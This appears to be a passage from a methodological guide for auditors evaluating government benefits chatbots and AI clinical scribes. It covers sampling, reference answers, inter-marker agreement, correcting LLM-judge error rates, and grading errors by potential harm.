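Statistical software can calculate margins of error that allow for clusters. *evalci* (2026), which describes one such program, reports that these margins can be more than three times as wide as the usual ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples, so an audit with six or ten clusters needs a statistician.

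### Languages, accents and confused wording

NAO suggests 50 to 100 cases for each subgroup that auditors want to analyse. That is enough to describe one group but often not enough to compare two. If the true error rates are 10% and 20%, auditors with 100 random conversations from each group would detect the difference only about half the time. With 200 from each, they would detect it about 80% of the time. If the rates are 5% and 10%, they would need about 430 from each group to have the same 80% chance.

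The two-version test described earlier needs fewer cases because differences in difficulty between questions affect both versions equally. For example, auditors could ask each of 200 questions twice, once in plain wording and once in the muddled wording of real messages.

| | Muddled version right | Muddled version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version right | 170 | 14 |
| Plain version wrong | 4 | 12 |

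The error rate is 8% for plain wording (16 of 200) and 13% for muddled wording (26 of 200). Both wordings were tested on the same questions, so, as in the comparison of Charlie with other tools, only the 18 questions on which the results differed count. Of these, 14 were answered wrongly only in the muddled wording and 4 only in the plain wording. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only 3% of the time. If the wordings had been tested on two separate sets of questions, a gap as large as the one between 8% and 13% would appear by chance about 10% of the time.

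A fluent speaker of each language should write the test questions from descriptions of claimants' situations, because a literal translation may be easier for the software than what people really type. A log may hold few real conversations in a minority language, in which case the auditors can mark them all. If there were only 80 in Somali last year, marking every one would leave no sampling error for that year.

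To compare an AI scribe's notes across accents, auditors can have actors with different accents record the same scripted consultations. If only one actor represents each accent, the auditors can't distinguish the effect of the accent from that of a quiet voice or fast speech. They need several speakers per accent and should treat each speaker's recordings as a cluster.

Auditors should also report accuracy by group, not only access. When GAO later returned to the Medicare help line, it separately examined access and waiting times for callers with limited English. A chatbot answers everyone immediately, so waiting times would be the same even if its answers in Spanish were much worse.

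The more groups auditors compare, the more likely they are to find a difference that isn't real. With ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Auditors should therefore name the two or three most important comparisons before they see any results, and treat the others as leads for further testing.

### When the supplier changes the model

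Test results apply only to the model versions sampled. Suppose auditors find no errors in 299 conversations, about half from an old model and half from its replacement. They can put the error rate for the whole period below 1%, but they have only about 150 conversations from the current model, so their upper bound for it is 2%. Auditors should sort the sample by version and, if they know the date of a change in advance, make each version a stratum.

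Financial auditors face a similar problem when they test transactions before the end of the year. In its manual, GAO tells them to do further work to cover the remaining months instead of assuming that nothing changed. Auditors of a chatbot could repeat a fixed set of questions after each update, as a department would to check for drift.

Repeating each question helps more when comparing two models than Zhou and colleagues' results suggest. If both models answer the same questions, the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models this way and found that most of the remaining uncertainty usually came from randomness in their answers, which can be reduced by averaging several answers to each question. On a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 percentage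 points for an unpaired comparison, 8 for a paired one, and between 2 and 4 for a paired one with averaging.

If those figures carry over to chatbots, auditors could easily miss a five-point drop in accuracy if they ask 164 questions once before an update and once after. They need several answers to each question from both versions. Since they usually can't go back to the old model, they have to collect its answers before they know whether there will be an update.

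Auditors can run a pilot to decide how many times to repeat each case. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a pilot that runs 100 cases ten times each and stops adding repeats once the random variation between runs is small compared with the differences between cases. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough to estimate the correlation, a more realistic number for a team that marks answers by hand.

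### A design for a small team

In about a month, two benefits specialists with some help from a statistician could test the chatbot that had 100,000 conversations. They would use a random sample of those conversations and a set of questions aimed at likely faults, and report the results for each separately.

| Part | Cases | Purpose | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 200 routine, 50 eligibility, 50 urgent | Overall error rate, to within about two points | 100 |
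| Second marking | 75 of those conversations, chosen at random | Agreement between markers | 25 |
| Written questions | 40 situations, in plain and muddled wording, three times each (240 replies) | Specific faults and the effect of wording | 68 |

The hours are based on 20 minutes to mark each conversation, an hour to write each of the 40 reference answers, two minutes to ask each question and five to mark each reply. The total of 193 hours is about two and a half weeks' work for two people.

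In the first week, the team would ask the department to preserve its log. The team would then check the log for gaps, sort the conversations and draw the sample. The specialists would write the 40 situations and their reference answers before reading any conversations. They would ask the chatbot all the questions within a few days, so that an update is less likely to interrupt the test, and spend the second and third weeks marking. In the fourth week, the statistician would weight the results, and the specialists would repeat the written questions if the supplier had changed the model.

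With only 40 situations, muddled wording would have to make a large difference before the team could distinguish it from chance, such as six situations that the chatbot failed only when the wording was muddled and none that it failed only when the wording was plain. The team should count the three replies to each version as a single result, decided by majority.

Fifty urgent conversations are enough to reveal an error rate of 20%, but if the team found no errors among them, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. To show that the rate was below 1%, the team would need 258 conversations with no errors. This is fewer than the 299 needed when a sample is a small share of the total, because 258 is over a quarter of the 1,000 urgent conversations. Marking the 208 extra conversations would take about 69 hours, so the office should decide before it draws the sample whether that assurance is worth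 another week of the two specialists' time.

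## Deciding what the right answer is

An error rate is only as accurate as the reference answers used to calculate it. If auditors mark 300 conversations against the old version of a rule that changed in April, a larger sample will make the error rate more precise without correcting it.

### From the rule to the reference answer

Auditors should take each reference answer from the law or official guidance in force on the day of the test, and keep a dated copy of the text. For example, the weekly earnings limit for people claiming Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for those who look after someone with a disability, was £151 in 2024–25, £196 in 2025–26 and £204 in 2026–27, according to Which?'s *Carer's Allowance explained*. If auditors ask a chatbot about the limit in March and mark its reply in May, they need the text from March. If nobody saved it, a web archive may have a copy, as one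 does of the government's full guide, *Carer's Allowance*.

Guidance can also be wrong. From 2015 to 2025, official guidance on averaging irregular earnings did not accurately reflect the law, according to the government's April 2026 press release *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled*. The government is reviewing over 200,000 cases and may reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers. A chatbot that repeated this guidance would have passed any test that took its reference answers from the same text. A specialist should therefore check answers about money and deadlines against the law as well. If the chatbot followed guidance that conflicts with the law, the citizen still got a wrong answer, but auditors should address their recommendation to whoever maintains the guidance, not to the chatbot's supplier.

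Next, the specialist lists the facts that a reply must contain and the statements that would mislead. A fact should be required only if leaving it out could easily lead someone who sent that message to do the wrong thing. If the message mentions that the carer lives in Leeds, for example, the reply needn't explain that people in Scotland apply for a different benefit. Requiring everything on the official page would make the reply too long, since the guide lists eight conditions for the carer alone and few people would read them all.

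The right answer often depends on something the person hasn't mentioned. LITRG, a British group that publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tested GOV.UK Chat, the British government's generative chatbot, in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a question from someone with a pension of £33,000 who wanted to know whether they had to give back their heating payment. The chatbot replied that they did not. That is right if they have no other income, but people have to give the payment back if their total taxable income is over £35,000. Further down in the reply, the chatbot did suggest checking whether their income was over the threshold.

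Auditors have to decide before the test how to mark a reply that opens with "No" and then gives a condition that could change the answer. A lenient marker would pass it because the condition is there, and a strict one would fail it because a worried reader may stop at "No". The strict mark seems better, since the chatbot could just as easily have begun with "It depends on your other income".

The reference answer should also state whether the chatbot should answer the question. GOV.UK Chat's developers prefer a partial answer, or none, to a misleading one, which is sensible when the guidance doesn't cover a question. Auditors can include a few questions that a chatbot should decline, such as which of two jobs a carer should give up. They can count refusals of these questions as correct, and report needless refusals separately from wrong answers.

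Finally, the auditors should ask the department to confirm the reference answers before the test. Otherwise officials may object only after publication, as Canada's tax agency did when it argued that the right answer often depends on callers' circumstances. To keep the test questions secret, the auditors can send the department's lawyers a list of rules without the questions. If the list has 150 rules and the test uses 40, the lawyers can't tell which 40. The auditors still make the final decision, and should record how they settled each objection.

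### One question about Carer's Allowance

Suppose the auditors invent a woman in Leeds who looks after her mother for 40 hours a week. Her mother receives the daily living part of Personal Independence Payment, one of the disability benefits that qualify. The woman earns £230 a week after tax and National Insurance (a payroll contribution), and pays a neighbour £40 a week to sit with her mother while she works. She asks the chatbot whether she can get Carer's Allowance, and gives it all these facts except that she pays the neighbour.

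The eligibility page of *Carer's Allowance* gives the earnings limit as £204 a week after tax, National Insurance and expenses. Someone who pays for care while at work can count the cost as an expense, up to half of their earnings, unless the paid carer is a close relative. The woman's countable earnings are therefore £190 (230 − 40), which is under the limit. Carers UK's *Carer's Allowance and the earnings limit* has a similar example, in which a £60 deduction brings a man's earnings to £150.

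The chatbot can't know about the neighbour, so the right answer is that she may qualify, depending on her expenses. The marking sheet could look like this:

| Item | Effect on the mark |
|---|---|
| The limit is £204 a week | Required for a complete answer |
| The limit applies after tax, National Insurance and expenses | Required for a complete answer |
| Expenses can include care she pays for while at work | Required for a complete answer |
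| Half of her pension contributions also count as an expense | Optional |
| She can't get the benefit because she earns £230 | Inaccurate |
| She definitely qualifies | Inaccurate |
| The limit is £196 or £151 | Inaccurate |

The specialist must judge which expenses to require. The woman is £26 over the limit. To close that gap with pension contributions, she would have to pay in £52 a week, which is unlikely on her wage. Many working carers, however, pay someone to cover for them.

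| Reply, in brief | Accurate? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| No, £230 is over the limit | No | No |
| You may qualify if you earn £204 or less a week after tax, National Insurance and expenses | Yes | No |
| The same, adding that paid care can count and asking whether she pays for any | Yes | Yes |
| The limit is £196 after expenses, which can include paid care | No | No |
| The chatbot can't assess her case and gives a telephone number | Needless refusal | Needless refusal |

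An audit that scored only accuracy would count the second reply as a success, because it repeats the official page almost word for word and contains nothing false. But the woman already knows that she has £230 left after tax and National Insurance. If she doesn't realise that the neighbour's £40 is an expense, she won't apply, and she could lose £86.45 a week, or about £4,500 a year.

Developers often score statements instead of whole replies. DSIT, the science and technology department, lists factual precision and factual recall among the measures for GOV.UK Chat. Precision is usually the share of a reply's statements that are true, and recall is the share of required facts that the reply contains. The second reply would score 100% for precision and 67% for recall, because it contains two of the three required facts. Average recall could be 67% even if every reply left out the one fact that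 mattered.

Auditors should not use a program that only measures how closely a reply's wording matches the reference answer. A reply that gives a limit as £196 instead of £204 can be otherwise identical to the correct one. *OpenGovCorpus*, a test built from 7,500 questions and answers on British government services, found that similarity scores failed to detect replies that didn't fit the circumstances of the person asking.

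Auditors can save time with ready-made questions. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) contains 22,066 questions and answers taken from text on GOV.UK, the government's website. A specialist would still have to check each answer against the current rules, because a set compiled before April would contain last year's limit.

### How GOV.UK Chat's developers mark its answers

In the internal phases of the Government Digital Service's first generative AI trial, experts assessed both the replies and the pages that the software had retrieved (*The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). Later, specialists from the tax authority scored answers, and the team compared the chatbot's replies with examples written by its content designers (ITPro, *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*).

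The team now also marks replies automatically. Its software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, runs a set of questions through the chatbot and compares the replies with the expected ones. The documentation mentions Amazon's Nova models as possible judges, while Anthropic's Claude models write the replies. Using a different company's model as the judge is sensible because a model may miss the kinds of mistake it makes itself.

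The operator's accuracy figure rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. The Government Digital Service attributes the rise to its data scientists and better underlying models. That is plausible, but to measure the improvement properly, an auditor would put the original questions to the current version and mark the old and new replies in the same way.

The 90% figure for GOV.UK Chat uses a strict definition of accuracy. Assessors rate a reply as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content, and many of the replies they rated inaccurate answered only part of the question. The figure therefore partly measures completeness, although the Government Digital Service lists factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate criteria. It isn't comparable with the 95% for AI Answers, the Canadian government's chatbot, because that figure is the share of replies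 without errors. Separate figures for accuracy and completeness would show how often GOV.UK Chat misinforms people and how often it only leaves something out.

In LITRG's test, the chatbot gave one plainly wrong reply. Asked whether someone who gave a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax, it said no tax would be due. The tax authority generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax. LITRG thought the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below 90%, but acknowledged that its own sample was much smaller and covered only tax.

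An auditor could learn a lot from the team's collection of questions with "ideal answers", which DSIT says is not publicly available. If the collection has no question about gifts of property, for example, the chatbot could score 90% without being tested on that rule.

### What to compare a clinical note with

An AI scribe has no official page to follow, so auditors need another record of what happened in the consultation.

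Auditors who script a consultation know every fact in advance and can play the same recording to each product. In the Netherlands, *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters* (Hoekman, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) used ten scripts, including consultations with a talkative companion, an interrupting nurse and a patient who spoke a regional dialect. Two physicians separately drafted summaries of what a good note should contain, then merged them into one agreed version that the suppliers never saw. Audit offices could copy this procedure.

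However, scripts tend to be tidier than real life. Hoekman and colleagues' volunteers read the scripts beforehand and recorded them in a soundproof room. Script writers also tend to make their characters say everything important aloud, so a scribe may do better on a script than in a clinic.

Real recordings avoid this problem. For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, clinicians in five specialties wrote their own notes from the audio and transcripts of 97 real visits, and two experts scored each of those notes and each of the AI scribe's. But a listener can't see the patient. If the doctor presses on a tender abdomen without commenting, the recording won't contain the finding, so neither the scribe nor the listener can write it down. Listeners can also mishear a drug name, so a second clinician should check anything that would count as an error.

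The doctor's signed note is the easiest reference to get, because it already exists, but it is also the worst. Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* that doctors add things nobody said. In their simulated consultations, one doctor recorded a high body mass index when the patient had mentioned only weight, and another wrote down specific blood tests after saying only "let's get some blood tests done". A scribe that accurately recorded the conversation would appear to have left things out when compared with such a note. And if the doctor began with the scribe's draft, any error the doctor missed will be in both versions.

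Suppose a draft contains five errors. The doctor corrects two, misses three and adds three findings from the physical examination. An auditor who compares the draft with the signed note will see five differences, the same as the number of errors, but only two of those differences reflect errors in the draft.

The best reference is therefore a list of relevant facts, which a clinician compiles from the audio before reading the draft or the signed note. The auditors should list separately any examination findings that nobody said aloud. The scribe couldn't have recorded these findings, but they are a reason to train doctors to narrate what they see.

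### Recent comparisons of scribes

Researchers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published a comparison of AI scribes and human clinicians in April 2026. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. They used a modified Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which covers ten qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness, for a maximum score of 50.

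The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. The widest gap Federal Practitioner reports was for a patient with back pain (43.8 against 20.3). Epocrates gives smaller gaps for chest pain (42.2 against 34.8) and heart failure (38.4 against 32.8). The researchers had deliberately made some recordings difficult, with accented speech in two, background noise in one and a medical mask in another.

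Foo and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with the same kind of scale. They ran four scribes during four simulated consultations in Australia. The scribes averaged between 40 and 45 points and the doctors averaged 38, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

Clinicians in the VA study only had to listen to a recording and write a note, whereas the Australian doctors took notes while questioning and examining the patient. This difference, along with VA's harder recordings, probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. An auditor who wants to know whether scribes have made patients' records worse should use the Australian kind of comparison, because the alternative to a scribe is usually a busy doctor typing. VA's kind is better for finding out how far scribes' notes fall short of a good note.

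Draper, Cox and Lamb-Riddell, whose affiliations include NHS England, tested seven AI scribes on eight recorded scenarios, comparing each summary with a human-checked transcript. Every product made errors, and 83.8% of the errors were omissions. Checking only for false statements would have missed about five in every six errors.

Results from real clinics are more favourable, but they don't establish how many errors remain in signed notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors compared 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments and gave the scribe's notes a higher total score. The scribe's notes were more thorough than the clinicians' (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83), a difference that can't be seen in the total. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 94.7% of a sample of 356 notes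 had no significant errors. The sample came from 7,545 notes that 31 physicians had produced with a scribe. If it was representative, about 400 of the 7,545 notes had at least one significant error.

| Source | Compared with | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Practitioner, on VA's study | Clinicians' notes from recordings | 5 visits, 11 scribes | Clinicians better in every case |
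| Foo and colleagues | Doctors' notes made during the visit | 4 visits, 4 scribes | Scribes 40 to 45 out of 50, doctors 38 |
| Draper and colleagues | Checked transcript | 8 scenarios, 7 scribes | 83.8% of errors were omissions |
| Hoekman and colleagues | Physicians' reference summaries | 10 scripts, 3 scribes | Correctness 4.21 out of 5, completeness 3.81 |
| *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* | Clinicians' notes | 18 pairs of notes | Scribe 37.06 out of 40, clinicians 34.6 |
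| Medical Economics | Physicians' review | 356 notes | Omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5% |

The headline result of the British health service's own large AI-scribe trial was a 23.5% increase in the time clinicians at nine London sites spent interacting directly with patients, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows 'transformative' patient benefits*. This is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence that the notes were right. A further evaluation is under way, and Morris, Shand and colleagues (2026) published its protocol in October as *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England*.

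VA's researchers could not report results for individual suppliers because of their contracts, and the raters saw unedited drafts. An audit office could address both limitations if it can obtain the suppliers' names and have doctors correct the drafts before the raters see them.

### Two markers and a referee

Even experts disagree about the quality of notes. Foo and colleagues had three experienced doctors rate every note and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.88 for thoroughness and 0.75 for accuracy, but 0.30 for freedom from hallucination and almost zero for freedom from bias. Auditors should therefore ask markers whether the note contains a particular fact, or whether the recording supports a particular statement, rather than to rate the note's general quality from 1 to 5.

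To check consistency, two people mark the same replies separately, without discussing them. Suppose they each mark 100 chatbot replies:

| | Marker B: right | Marker B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marker A: right | 84 | 6 |
| Marker A: wrong | 4 | 6 |

They agree on 90 replies, which sounds good. But most replies are right, so two careless markers who passed nearly everything would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

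κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Marker A passes 90% of the replies and marker B passes 88%. If they marked at random at those rates, they would both pass 79.2% and both fail 1.2%, so chance agreement is 80.4%. They actually agree on 90% of the replies, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804), or 0.49, which means that the markers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

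Kappa tends to be low when errors are rare. If half of the replies had been wrong and the markers had still agreed on 90 of the 100, kappa would have been 0.80. Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the marks in the table it gives 0.88. Hoekman and colleagues report 0.827 on a version of Gwet's coefficient for five-point scales, which isn't comparable with a kappa. An auditor can avoid the confusion by publishing the four counts, which anyone can use to calculate either measure.

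Six replies failed with both markers and 16 failed with at least one, so the error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 16%, depending on how the disputed replies are settled.

A third specialist should settle each dispute without knowing who gave which mark, a step called adjudication. If an ambiguous marking sheet caused the dispute, the auditors should correct the sheet and re-mark every reply to that question. The third specialist should also check some replies that both markers passed, perhaps 20, because two people can easily miss the same omission.

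### Language models as markers

A language model can mark 10,000 replies in the time a specialist takes to mark a few dozen. It will make mistakes, but auditors can adjust the overall error rate to account for them if they know how often they occur. This requires two figures, which auditors get by having people mark some of the same replies: sensitivity (Se), the share of wrong replies that the model flags as wrong, and specificity (Sp), the share of right replies that it passes.

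The share of replies that the model flags, *q*, combines the errors it catches with its false alarms, as in the earlier formula for an imperfect marker. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges that relationship to find the true error rate, *p*:

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose the model flags 12% of replies as wrong, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. Of 10,000 replies, about 933 are wrong. The model flags about 747 of those, along with about 453 correct replies. More than a third of its flags are false alarms, so the auditors can't treat the flagged replies as a list of errors.

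The formula dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models, together with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the human checks. That uncertainty can be large. Suppose the two figures come from 200 randomly chosen replies, of which people marked 20 wrong and 180 right. The model flagged 16 of the 20 and passed 171 of the 180. By the usual approximation, the margin around the corrected 9.3% is about 4.5 percentage points. If the auditors had used only the 200 human marks, they would have reported 10% with a margin of about 4.2 points, so adding the 10,000 automatic marks would have made the estimate slightly less precise.

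*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an estimator called PPI++ that makes better use of the same data. It starts with the error rate found by the human markers and adjusts it. In the example, the model flagged 12.5% of the 200 replies but only 12% of the whole log, so the 200 were probably slightly worse than average. With the best weight for these figures, about 0.6, the estimate becomes 10% + 0.6 × (12% − 12.5%), or 9.7%, with a margin of about three points. The method works only if the human-marked replies are a random sample from the same log.

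Neither method can compensate for a poor marker. The simple correction requires the model to flag wrong replies more often than right ones, an assumption that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. The correction becomes unstable when the difference between those two rates is small. Suppose the true error rate is 10% and the model has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.70. It will flag 33% of replies. If the auditors overestimate its specificity by five percentage points, the formula will give an error rate of 23%.

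Auditors also need to check the marker again whenever the material changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing sensitivity and specificity for a different model's answers assumes the marker is equally accurate on both models' answers. Suppose a supplier's update makes a chatbot's replies longer, and the marker now wrongly flags 8% of correct replies instead of 5%. If the true error rate stays at 9.3%, the marker will flag 14.7% of replies. Using the old figures, the auditors would calculate an error rate of 13.0% and wrongly report that the chatbot had got worse.

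*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports such checks well. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and first tested it on 164 pairs. The model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (0.871) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (0.968). The counts show readers how much evidence supports each figure. The researchers then corrected the results for 65,704 pairs, with intervals that allowed for uncertainty in both the model's accuracy and the choice of papers. They acknowledged assuming that the model was equally accurate throughout.

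Auditors who use a language model as a marker should document enough for the department to repeat the marking and challenge it:

- the reference answers, with dated copies of their sources
- the marker's exact version, settings and instructions
- how the auditors chose the replies for human marking, and whether the people could see the model's marks
- the four counts behind sensitivity and specificity, separately for each language, user group or chatbot version that the auditors compare
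- the flagged rate, the corrected rate and its margin

Auditors should keep every earlier version of the marker's instructions. If they adjusted those instructions to match the human marks, they need a fresh set of human marks to measure the marker's sensitivity and specificity, just as a supplier needs fresh questions for a final test.

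## Weighing errors by the harm they could do

Auditors can calculate an error rate by marking every reply right or wrong, but that rate gives all errors the same weight. A chatbot that fails to offer a widow condolences and an AI scribe that records the wrong drug have each made one error. Two chatbots can both be 95% accurate even if one mostly gets office names wrong and the other mostly gets deadlines wrong.

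Sorting errors by kind, as Ontario's auditors did with hallucinations, wrong drugs and omissions, only partly shows how harmful they could be. For example, an omission could leave out a patient's hobby or an allergy. Auditors also need severity classes, which group errors by the harm they could do.

### Two four-class scales

To choose a class, markers should ask what could happen to the person if nobody corrected the error, whether the reader would notice it before acting, and whether anyone could undo the harm afterwards. For example, a claimant who posts a form to a closed office finds out when it comes back, but one who is wrongly told she isn't eligible has no reason to ask again.

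For the invented housing benefit chatbot, the scale might look like this:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The person could lose their home or months of income, probably wouldn't notice in time, and couldn't easily get it back | Tells someone on day 40 that the deadline has passed, when a hospital stay gave them 90 days |
| Serious | The person could lose money or run up a debt, but an appeal or repayment plan could put it right | Gives last year's earnings limit, so the person claims too much and has to repay it |
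| Moderate | The person loses time or a small sum and soon finds out | Names the wrong form, which the office sends back well before the deadline |
| Minor | The error doesn't affect what the person does | Uses a department's old name |

The same false statement can belong to different harm classes depending on when the claimant asks. If the chatbot gives a deadline of 30 days instead of 90 to someone on day 10, they will just apply early. The auditors' invented claimants therefore need dates as well as circumstances. Real conversations often don't include the date, and markers could then assume the worst harm reasonably likely for someone who sent that message.

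A scribe needs a different scale because its reader is a clinician:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Could cause death or lasting injury, and the next reader has no reason to doubt it | Leaves out a penicillin allergy, or records ten times the prescribed dose |
| Serious | Could change diagnosis or treatment, but someone would probably notice before lasting harm | Records a referral that nobody made, so the patient waits for an appointment |
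| Moderate | Causes extra work without changing treatment | Gives the wrong year for an old operation |
| Minor | Has no clinical effect | Misspells the patient's employer |

Two people should assign the classes separately, as they would when marking replies right or wrong. They will probably disagree more often about severity than about whether an error exists, so they need several worked examples for each class.

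### How doctors graded the errors in 450 notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to grade scribe errors by the harm they could do. Inspectors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs cited it to show that chat tools could endanger patients.

The researchers ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly simulated visits to a family doctor. In most experiments, GPT-4 wrote notes from the transcripts, and the researchers changed the prompt or the sequence of steps between experiments. They recruited 50 doctors, and two checked every sentence of each note and its transcript. A sentence in the note was labelled a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a sentence in the transcript was labelled an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An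 error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and otherwise minor. A clinician with over 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17%) |

The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so an auditor who checked only for invented content would have missed most of the major errors. The paper concludes that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm because a larger share of them were major, which is true when comparing a single hallucination with a single omission.

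The rates also look low partly because they are per sentence. The 370 major errors in 450 notes average about 0.8 per note. Some of these may concern the same fact, since an allergy the patient mentioned in three sentences could count as three omissions. Even so, there was about one hallucination for every 2.4 notes, while a doctor who reads "1.47%" may think that about one note in 70 has a problem.

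Averages over 18 experiments don't describe any particular product. They apparently include a batch of notes that clinicians wrote and one in which the software revised a deliberately bad note. The results changed a great deal with the prompt:

| Version (25 notes each) | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3, structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
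| Experiment 5, model lists the facts before writing the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Experiment 8, structured prompt with a revised style section | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Experiment 11, output in fixed fields | 2 | 0 | 54 |

Major errors ranged from 72 in Experiment 5 to two in Experiment 11, although every experiment used the same model. Having the model list the facts before writing the note made the notes much worse, even though it seems like a sensible precaution. These results are good evidence for VA OIG's argument that the department should test and refine the prompts its clinicians use. They also give auditors a reason to ask for new results whenever a supplier changes the model's instructions.

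The two best versions probably look better than they are. The researchers chose them after seeing the results and had been adjusting prompts on the same kind of consultations, which again raises the problem of testing on development data. Finding no major omissions in 25 notes is also consistent with major omissions in up to 11% of notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product they were improving, and they used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Audit offices should copy the marking method but measure the error rates themselves.

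### The British risk matrix

Asgari and colleagues went on to score the major errors with a method from British clinical safety work. Hospitals and suppliers rate each hazard, meaning something that could harm a patient, by how likely it is and how bad the consequence would be. They then read a score from a matrix. This version comes from a safety report on the NHS's *Core Information Standard*:

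| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A score of 4 or 5 is unacceptable, and the organisation has to eliminate or control the hazard. It may accept a 3 only if reducing the risk further is impractical, and a 2 if the cost of reducing it further would outweigh the benefit. A score of 1 requires no action.

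The consequence rating depends on the number of patients as well as the injury. One death is rated "major" and several deaths "catastrophic". A short-term minor injury is rated "minor" for one patient and "significant" for several. The number of patients matters for software because it can repeat a mistake in thousands of records before anyone notices.

Suppose a hospital lists as a hazard that its scribe will leave out a drug allergy. The hospital assumes that one patient could die and rates the likelihood as very low, which gives a score of 2. If the auditors point out that the same fault could kill several patients, the consequence becomes catastrophic and the score rises to 3. If they also find that the likelihood is low rather than very low, the score rises to 4, which is unacceptable.

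The standard describes likelihood only in words, such as "Possible" for medium. Asgari and colleagues replaced these with percentages, from below 1% for very low to above 90% for very high. Percentages are easier to check, but the bands are coarse. If doctors in a province wrote 100,000 notes a day with scribes, an error in 0.9% of notes would be rated very low in likelihood but happen 900 times a day. A supplier that cut an error from 9% of notes to 2% would get the same score. A sample of 25 notes is also too small to establish the lowest band, since it takes 299 notes without the error to show that the rate is below 1%.

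The matrix is therefore better for deciding what to test than for reporting how a system performed. Auditors can ask for the hospital's hazard log, which lists hazards and their scores, and look for serious hazards whose likelihood is based on someone's opinion. They can then test a few of these and recalculate their scores.

### What hospitals in England have to do about scribes

In England, the standard DCB0129 requires this kind of risk assessment from manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 requires it from organisations that use health IT. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions date from 2018 and do not adequately address the risks of newer technologies, including AI and the ambient voice technology in scribes. Health bodies must "have regard to" the standards but don't have to comply with them, though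 a revision will probably tighten this requirement. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for a consultation on revising the standards.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, published on 29 July 2026, gives more specific advice. It tells organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, complete the DCB0160 safety case and hazard log, and ask the supplier for evidence of the product's error and omission rates, including tests by the kind of clinicians who will use it. It also requires users to review and approve outputs before anyone acts on them. One hazard it describes is a scribe recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

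Auditors could adopt several points in NHS England's guidance on AI scribes as criteria almost word for word. It wants organisations to audit their clinical documentation continually and to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The rules also apply to pilots, which can last up to four months, whereas American federal agencies can exempt theirs. But the guidance sets no maximum error rate, so a hospital could follow all of it without deciding what error rate would make it stop using a scribe. Auditors should ask what that rate is and who chose it.

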